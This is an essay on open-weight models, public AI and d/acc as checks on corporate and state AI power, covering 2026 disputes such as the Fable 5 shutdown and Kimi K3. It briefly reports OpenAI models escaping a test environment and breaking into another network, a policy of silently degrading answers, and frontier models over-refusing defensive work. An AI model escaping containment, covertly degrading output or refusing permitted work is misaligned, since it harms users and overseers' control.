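# Decentralised and Public AI as a Check on Concentrated AI Power

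## What countervailing AI is and why it is proposed

Countervailing AI is AI capability held by people outside the few organisations that control the strongest systems, so that those organisations cannot act unchecked. These outsiders may be ordinary users, universities, courts or foreign governments, and proposals differ a good deal over which of them should get which capabilities. The proposals all respond to a concern about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. As of late 2026, a handful of companies build these models, and governments with authority over those companies can give them orders, sometimes at a few hours' notice.

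There are two kinds of power to check, corporate and state. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, finds that a small number of private companies decide what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. States meanwhile keep their hold over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. A counterweight that works against only one of them could leave the other stronger.

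### Weights, compute and the layers of production

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and anyone with the finished file and enough chips can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through its own service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data and code stay private. For questions of power, the main difference is who can withdraw access to the model. A company can switch off a service, but developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

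Training or running a model also takes compute, meaning chips and the electricity to power them. Chips are the bottom layer of AI production and probably the layer with the fewest suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the chips that AI developers use for training.

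In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the computing power of large groups of AI chips in data centres) at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. These figures predate the construction of 2026. They are also broken down by country rather than by owner, so they don't show how few companies hold the US share.

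Training, the next layer up, turns compute and data into weights, and the barrier is money. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The years don't quite match, and investment covers much besides training runs, but the gap of about thirty to one would remain large even after substantial adjustments. Segal counts forty notable models released in 2024 from the United States, fifteen from China and three from Europe, though "notable" is a broad category. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation.

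Applications, the products that other firms build on the models, are at the top. Many companies compete here, though many of their products depend on the same few models. A single model, Anthropic's Fable 5, had reached hundreds of millions of people by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Governments can apply pressure at nearly every layer. According to *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025), a state can, for example, cut a firm off from the electricity grid or state-backed cloud services, restrict its supply of semiconductors, require it to use government-controlled data centres, or slow it down with mandatory outside safety tests. The paper also stresses that states and AI firms often strengthen each other. Governments subsidise their national champions, which supply surveillance systems and military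 technology in return. Anyone building a counterweight has to ask which layers it would control. A group that downloads open weights still needs access to chips, which raises the question of whether control of chips determines who holds power.

### Two displays of power over access

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts and most of what followed as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

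On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, his department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for the danger that an adversary might sabotage national security systems. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two threats contradictory in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), since one treats the company as a security risk and the other treats its product as essential to security. He refused partly for a technical reason, that frontier systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. His other reason was political. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements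 and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

Amodei published that refusal on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies started cutting off access within days, and the formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars.

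Two courts have since disagreed. In August the District Court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation was arbitrary. The department had feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a copy of the model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the two restrictions were only terms in a contract.

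A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about overly constrained models failing during important operations, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it probably will. Whichever side wins, a company tried to limit a government through its terms of service, and the government was able to punish it long before either court ruled.

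The second episode was quicker. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which in this case amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other publicly available models could do the same.

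Eighteen days of private negotiation followed. A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the same day OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable 5's return on 1 July. Anthropic had made promises in exchange, including one, according to DW, to detect and address security risks proactively.

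The government may have had good grounds, as five Democratic senators acknowledge in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a clear statutory process. The senators object that the government applied a secret standard, gave no notice, and told Congress little about a power that Congress had delegated. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had still not published. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) concludes that the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning, a risk that also affects everyone who depends on those products.

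The two cases also show that access to a model is harder to take away from users who hold their own copy. Anthropic could not have taken Claude away from the Department of War, which had it on its own systems. The public lost access to Fable 5 in an evening because it used the model through a service.

### Countervailing power before AI

The word "countervailing" comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that economists had looked to competitors to restrain a large firm and had overlooked its customers, suppliers and workers. Steelworkers who faced a few big employers built a strong union, and retail chains such as Sears bought enough to force down manufacturers' prices. Galbraith thought that power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other, because a powerful firm's profits give the other side a reason to organise for a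 share. But he didn't think this always happens without help, and he saw helping the weaker side as a major task of government. The standard example is the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected American workers' right to organise.

Galbraith also argued that the mechanism fails when demand outruns supply, because a seller then does not need any particular buyer, and a firm and its union can easily settle by passing the cost on to the public. He had inflation in mind, but an AI company with more customers than chips to serve them is arguably in the same position.

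James Madison addressed the political version of the problem in Federalist 51, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He asks how to keep each branch of a government from taking over the others. His answer is to give those who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the rest, rather than rely on their good character. The famous line "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition" refers to the motives. Madison still considers elections the primary control on government, and the rivalry of the branches an extra precaution.

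A fairly good test for countervailing AI is whether the institution using it has both the means and the motive to check concentrated power. A publicly funded laboratory that answers to the minister it ought to restrain has the means but may lack the motive, while a newspaper with no access to a strong model has the motive but lacks the means. Critics of spreading AI could cite Madison's point that a government must first be able to control the governed, and then be obliged to control itself.

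Both texts apply only partly to AI, because anyone, including a criminal, can copy downloaded model weights and put them to other uses, which is not possible with a trade union or a Senate.

### Four ways a rival capability can restrain power

The simplest effect of AI controlled by others is that people can switch providers. After the June shutdown, the senators warned that companies and governments, including American ones, might hedge by adopting Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the shutdown. The prospect of losing customers gives an AI company, and the government with authority over it, a reason to behave predictably. That reason is weak if the alternative is much worse, and customers who switch may only be exposing themselves to a different government's power. The senators themselves listed censorship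 and espionage among the dangers of Chinese models.

Rival AI models can also be useful for defence. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network. According to a letter from Senator Schiff's office, the victim had to rely on a Chinese model for digital forensics and incident response because American frontier models refused too much of the work. Developers build in those refusals to stop attackers, who make many of the same requests.

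Using AI to watch the powerful is harder to illustrate with real events, but a hypothetical case shows how it could work. Suppose a parliament's audit office wants to know whether a ministry has been buying location data on citizens. A capable model could read every contract the ministry has signed, match payments to suppliers and flag the ones that look wrong. This is the same assembling of scattered records that Amodei feared, but applied to officials. The office could lose access to the model, though, if it rented it from a company that the same government could order to cut it off.

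Alternatives also give bargaining power to whoever has them. The best example from 2026 is uncomfortable because the buyer was the most powerful military in the world, and it was bargaining against a limit on surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised such concerns. He was playing one seller off against another, as Galbraith's big buyer does. A small state with a decent model of its own could press a frontier company for better terms in the same way, but a larger number of suppliers does not by itself give weak buyers that power.

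### The proposals and the case against them

Advocates of open release want developers to publish the weights of strong models, so that anyone can run them and nobody can withdraw them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes d/acc, a programme to speed up defensive, decentralised and democratic technology ahead of other kinds. Supporters of public AI want models, data or compute that are publicly funded or governed and open to general use. Others want the middle powers, states other than the US and China with enough money, talent or industry to matter in AI, to build a frontier model together. A more modest plan would leave frontier development as it is but give courts, legislatures and watchdogs access to frontier AI, partly to guard against coups in which AI replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Opponents of spreading powerful AI answer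 that wider access makes a dangerous capability more dangerous, because attackers get it too. They would rather strictly control the few who have it.

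## The case for releasing model weights to everyone

Advocates of open release want the public to hold its own copies of strong models, so that a shutdown like Fable 5's could not cut everyone off. They want enough good open models that no single company or government can decide who gets to use advanced AI, though few want to abolish closed models.

### What a download changes and what it does not

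Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they ask it. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a hospital's records or to a language its developer neglected, and it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

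Once a model's weights are released, other organisations can adapt and use it. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help investigate. It ran a version that Nvidia had compressed to run faster, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face had to wait for Z.ai's approval.

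Anyone who downloads the weights also keeps their copy, whatever the developer or a government later decides, though governments can still discourage its use in other ways. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the summer's dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most organisations that want to use it will rent machines.

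Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer-service agent. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the company told Reuters it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers. A government could stop Airbnb from using these models by giving orders to those providers, so only a holder of the weights with enough chips of its own is fully protected.

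Someone who downloads only a model's weights also can't rebuild the model from scratch or train its successor, because they lack the training data and code. Brookings distinguishes these open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the data and the code that produced the weights. If the developer of an open-weight model stops publishing new versions, users are left with a model that falls further behind. There are signs that some developers may stop. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

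### From OpenAI's founding to Llama

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in its founding announcement that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. Elon Musk, then the laboratory's co-chair, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because then no small group could have powers that everyone else lacked. The founders encouraged their researchers to publish and said they would share any patents.

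OpenAI's founders did not promise to release every model. Within weeks of its launch, Sutskever wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building powerful AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with Musk. In 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for months because it feared misuse, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a service. *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China* (Yang, 2025) reported that OpenAI released its next open-weight language models after GPT-2 on 5 August 2025. By then OpenAI made its money by selling access to closed models.

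Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, developed the argument in more detail in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models. Many of the white paper's contributors had links to OpenAI or Google.

Howard starts from the premise that nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse. For example, a manufacturer could not build a computer that refuses to send a blackmail threat. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore end up limiting the public to restricted access, such as a filtered chat service, while a few people inside the developers keep the full version. If AI becomes very powerful, the people with full access will have an enormous advantage, and everyone who cares about power will try to join them.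 Rich organisations can train their own models. Others can use theft, bribery or blackmail, or work their way into senior posts at the companies and the agencies that license them. Howard expects the richest and the least scrupulous to end up with the strongest AI, and everyone else to be unable to resist them.

He would instead regulate what people do with models. He would hold users liable for harm, require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure that infrastructure, including the benchtop DNA printers that someone might use to make a pathogen. He argues that most people will use powerful models to create and to protect. That may well be true, but it is enough to justify releasing the weights only if those people can prevent or repair the damage that a few others can do.

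Events since 2023 have also complicated two of his premises. Howard thought an organisation could get its own frontier model for about $100 million, which most governments and large companies could afford, so attempts at control looked futile. The cost now runs into billions. This makes control more practicable, but it also shrinks the group with full access, which is the outcome he feared. He also held that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, with no customer involved.

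Howard later co-founded Answer.AI, a research company that publishes its tools. One of them, released in 2024, lets people fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on two gaming graphics cards. He also campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of very large models responsible for the models' safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Mark Zuckerberg made a more commercial case in July 2024, in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1, then Meta's largest open-weight model. He compared AI to operating systems, where the free Linux overtook closed versions of Unix partly because so many companies improved it. He had also learned not to depend on a rival's platform, because Apple controlled what Meta could build for phones. Meta did not sell access to its models, so it lost little by giving them away.

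Zuckerberg also argued that if everyone has models of roughly the same generation, governments and large institutions, which have more compute, can hold bad actors with less compute in check. This depends on those governments and institutions staying ahead. It gives no reason to think that open models would help weaker parties restrain a government or company with far more chips, as a counterweight must.

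A week after Zuckerberg's essay, the Biden White House concluded in a report that there was no need for now to restrict companies from making key components of powerful AI systems widely available, according to Fortune (2024). But in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In an article on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, Gizmodo observed that American technology giants had largely moved away from open models in favour of proprietary ones that could earn more. Meta hasn't abandoned open models altogether, since the Reuters report of November 2026 lists its Muse Glimmer among American open-weight models. But OpenAI and Meta both decided model by model whether to release weights, rather than treating openness as a lasting commitment, and they usually kept a model closed when they had more to lose by releasing it.

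### Permission and insurance

Andy Konwinski, a researcher and co-founder of the data company Databricks, worries about access to AI. His main example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* is a 2026 Anthropic policy that allowed the company to silently degrade some answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". He thinks an institution that controls access to frontier AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder, however thoughtful its staff.

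Konwinski compares AI with the internet, which telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to close. It stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols and a web that anyone could build on without permission. The comparison is encouraging but leaves out the cost, since a student could write a web server, whereas a frontier model takes billions of dollars to train. Konwinski seems to recognise this, because he proposes a research commons rather than openness regardless of the consequences. The commons would have public and philanthropic money and frontier-scale compute, so that scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He accepts that it would never match the largest laboratories' budgets, and hopes that having less money would lead its scientists to ideas those laboratories overlook.

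Money was also the main obstacle discussed in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a March 2026 conversation between Ball and Nathan Lambert. Ball had worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, trains open models at AI2, a non-profit research institute. They spoke as news broke that the Department of War had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision both opposed.

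Ball expects people to depend on advanced AI for much of what they say and do. Because the technology also matters to national security, he expects the government to want control of it, for both legitimate and bad reasons. He foresees a conflict lasting decades, in which "open weight is the insurance policy". He had met foreign officials who feared that an American president who was angry with, say, Brazil might turn off every public service there that ran on American closed models. The action against Anthropic gave American companies reason for the same fear. Ball pointed out that the government can regulate any commercial relationship, so customers will look for AI that doesn't require one.

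Lambert agreed about the demand but asked who would pay for the supply. Companies sometimes give away one product to sell more of another, a strategy known as commoditising the complement, and people often expect Meta to do this with AI models. But Lambert said nobody has ever done it with something that costs a trillion dollars to make. AI2 has a budget of around $100 million and can train decent models. If he had to raise that sum again, he said, he would mostly try to befriend a billionaire. He could also imagine a consortium in which companies too small to build a frontier model each contribute millions of dollars. Ball suggested sovereign wealth funds and pension funds, though he thought a global consortium would probably be bad for the world, and Lambert thought it would make worse AI.

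They were also pessimistic about the quality of open models. Lambert was certain that the gap between open and closed models would widen. He also thought that weights matter less than they used to, because a model needs tools and supporting software to work as well as Claude does, and running a very large one could cost $100,000 a day in rented chips. Ball was optimistic about open models in the long run but fairly pessimistic about the next five years. This is a serious weakness if open models are meant to serve as insurance, because he also said that those five years would matter quite a bit.

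Lambert and Ball both wanted someone to maintain a good enough open alternative, but neither wanted open models to win outright. Lambert doubted that AI could pay for itself if every model were free, and Ball called a world of interchangeable models bleak. To support the open alternative, Ball proposed a financial market in compute, where a small developer could buy chip time in advance, much as companies buy electricity.

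### The fight over Kimi K3

Officials in Washington had considered acting against Chinese open-weight models well before the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American users who had no licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Other officials, some of whom later left, stopped both plans because they worried about stifling innovation.

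On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and it planned to release the weights on the 27th. The model rivalled the best American models on some coding tests and was much cheaper. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives its price as $15 per million output tokens (the small units of text by which developers charge), compared with $50 for Fable 5. Within days, Axios reported that the US administration might ban such models.

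On 19 July, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, opposed restrictions. He wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Two days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios that the Chinese models were excellent and that Americans should use them.

The administration wanted to oppose Moonshot without opposing open weights, so it distinguished between kinds of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials treated small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development and called covert, industrial-scale distillation theft. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this second way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent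 said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for such cases.

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, protect customers from depending on a single supplier, and let many outsiders look for flaws. It says that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on 24 July, and the original version has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face.

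The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably strong models. They want policymakers to provide compute for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. The letter does not mention China, although the restrictions under discussion concerned Chinese models.

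Google and OpenAI signed the open letter over the weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed by 2 August, and Microsoft put the number above 270 a day later. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he did not support a ban but disputed the claims about safety and defence.

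The lobbying appears to have worked, at least for a time. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that the White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce debated options including sanctions, the trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. According to the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised the opposition. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

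On 4 August, Trump administration officials previewed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text explicitly says nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. However, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told industry executives at the preview that they might add open models later. The administration left Chinese models for separate talks.

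The US government had still not settled that question by December. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. New rules in November restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which may slow Chinese developers but does not restrict their published models.

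The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters described this as a way to embarrass companies out of using the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

On 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees went further, recommending that Chinese models be barred from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Another of their twelve recommendations is an American open-weight initiative, so they share the letter's main aim. They also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models,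 were all Chinese, and a ban that came before good American replacements would leave many users with closed models or much weaker open ones. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Who profits from open weights

Many of the companies that signed the July letter stand to make money from open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes what several of them could gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and it will need new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in building their own chips. Replit sells software tools built on other companies' models, and open models give it cheaper and more adaptable options. OpenAI had to work closely with the government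 before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and may want officials to have less say over which models companies can offer. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with security tacked on.

Huang acknowledged Nvidia's commercial interest to Axios, saying that great AI means more use and that more use means Nvidia sells a lot more computers. He added that the world needs both open and closed models, and that other industries would benefit as the technology spreads. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, similarly said that Chinese models would put pressure on prices, which every company that buys AI would welcome. Sacks countered that the closed laboratories have at least as much to gain from restrictions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) found that a company's source of income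 partly predicts its position, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

This reply is fair but limited. If both sides have money at stake, we can't use their motives to judge who is right about security or competition. Galbraith would not have objected to the profit motive, because he expected large buyers to restrain large sellers for selfish reasons. Self-interest may be more dependable than the goodwill of an AI laboratory's founders.

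The signatories' interests affect what kind of counterweight they are likely to support. Nvidia gains when more people run models, whoever made them, and it already dominates the market for the chips that run them. Wider use of open weights could therefore shift some of the power held by companies that train models to Nvidia. The signatories' interests may also change, as Meta's did. In the letter, they ask a good deal of policymakers, but none of them commits to releasing a model or paying for one.

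## The case for building defensive and decentralised technology first

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same capability. Vitalik Buterin thinks that what people build, and in what order, matters as much as who holds it. He set out this view, which he calls d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and answered his critics in *d/acc* (2025). Like supporters of open weights, he fears that a few people will control AI, but he thinks many enthusiasts for decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence. If attacking is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently.

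### Why easy defence favours small groups

Buterin starts from geography. Mountains made Switzerland hard to invade, so its people could govern themselves without a strong protector. The peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, stayed out of reach of lowland states for similar reasons. On the Eurasian steppe, where nothing stopped a mounted army, people had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that anyone who wants freer societies should look for ways to give the rest of the world the kind of protection that mountains and rivers provide.

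Like terrain, technology can make people easier or harder to control. Distance used to protect people from a bad ruler, as did the ruler's limited attention. Modern transport weakened the protection of distance, and Buterin fears that AI will remove the limit on attention. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin argues that the same management tools could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

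He concludes that developers should choose what to speed up and favour technology that makes defence easier without handing more power to a central authority. He doesn't expect the profit motive to lead them to that choice. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved so much partly because people who worried about the climate funded the research.

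Defensive technology does not protect freedom as reliably as the Swiss example suggests. A castle is an excellent defence, but the lord who could afford one ruled the peasants around it. Buterin says he wants the Swiss kind of defence, not the feudal kind, so it must also be cheap enough for ordinary people to own. He rejects safety through central control, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a surveillance device, because the central authority is often a source of danger itself. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

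### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into biological, physical, cyber and informational defence. The last two differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They agree that a thief who empties a digital wallet is an attacker, but often disagree about whether someone who makes a misleading political claim is one.

For biological defence, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters in buildings already slow the virus, and a pocket tester can detect it in a single breath or in fifteen minutes of room air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months. The scenario isn't a forecast, but its arithmetic is sound. If each case would otherwise infect three people, filters that halve transmission reduce that to 1.5, and masks that cut it by a further 40 percent reduce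 it to 0.9. Since each case then infects fewer than one other person on average, the epidemic shrinks without a lockdown.

His example of physical defence is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts, so he values anything that lets people manage without distant suppliers. But one company, SpaceX, owns Starlink and can switch it off, so the household solar panels and batteries he also recommends fit his programme better.

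In cyber defence, Buterin puts much of his hope in zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Someone with a digitally signed passport could prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of a country without revealing which one. The site could then keep out automated accounts without collecting the kind of personal records that Amodei feared AI would assemble.

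Informational defence includes Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Its algorithm publishes notes that people across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so a large faction can't get a note published just by voting together. X's owner could still change the algorithm.

These tools would make people harder to infect, spy on or deceive. But an air filter would not have helped someone who lost access to Fable 5 in June, and a zero-knowledge proof does not help an auditor read a ministry's contracts. So d/acc does more to limit the damage done by whoever controls frontier AI than to give anyone the means to restrain them.

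Defensive and decentralised technology also needs funding. Buterin concedes that the leading projects in most of these fields are proprietary, and that avoiding central control rules out many of the usual ways to earn revenue. One of his remedies is quadratic funding, in which a project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a matching fund pays the difference between that total and the donations. A hundred people giving $1 each would secure $10,000, while one person giving $100 would secure $100. The formula rewards broad support, but Buterin accepts the common criticism that it becomes a popularity contest and neglects obscure software that everything else depends on.

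His newer design, deep funding, asks human jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the answers to the remaining questions, and those that agree most closely with the jurors are given the most weight. This might help a fund spend its money more sensibly, but someone still has to provide the money.

### Making know-how spread

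In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Buterin turns from what people build to how know-how spreads. An organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, reinvest the gains and pull further ahead. In the past, large organisations grew clumsy, and their know-how leaked out as employees changed jobs and competitors took products apart. Buterin argues that economies of scale now outpace this spread of know-how. Automation makes a large organisation easier to run, and a software company can let people use a product without letting them inspect or change it.

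A closed AI model is probably the clearest example of a technology that people can use for years without learning how to make it. Competitors can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs.

Buterin concludes that societies should require know-how to spread rather than wait for it to happen. One way is to mandate common standards, as the European Union does by making phone manufacturers use the same charging port so that none can lock in customers with its own. Another is the copyleft licence, which lets anyone use and modify a piece of software but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its code on the same terms. He also favours limits on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from taking their skills to a rival.

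The most combative tool is adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for products that plug into a platform without its owner's permission. Examples include ad blockers and independent apps for reading a social network. These products let users leave part of a service without losing the rest, which reduces the platform's power over them. Platform owners usually try to block such products, by technical means or in court, so the products' makers need some legal protection.

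These tools have limits at the AI frontier. Ordinary copyleft applies only when a company distributes software, so it doesn't cover a company that runs a model only on its own servers, although stricter licences do cover online services. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, already refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses. That has helped know-how to spread, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, but they still needed billions of dollars to compete. None of these tools makes chips more widely available. Several also depend on governments, so they could weaken the companies while leaving the state as strong as before.

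### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, thinks it is a mistake to steer technology deliberately. He is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which calls for pushing technology forward as fast as possible. He debated Buterin in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast that a16z crypto released on 25 March. Its parent, the investment firm a16z, reposted the podcast on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*.

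Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue that faster progress in all areas breaks monopolies by itself, because a leader's advantage becomes obsolete before the leader can entrench it. In their view, rules meant to slow progress protect whoever is already ahead.

Whether this works depends on how AI capability grows. If a leader and a follower both double their capability every year, a leader who starts six months ahead stays six months ahead. But Buterin pointed out to 80,000 Hours that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In a toy model where capability grows at a rate equal to its own square, a leader who starts at 2 reaches 10 after 0.4 units of time, while a follower who starts at 1 reaches about 1.7, so the lead grows from twofold to sixfold.

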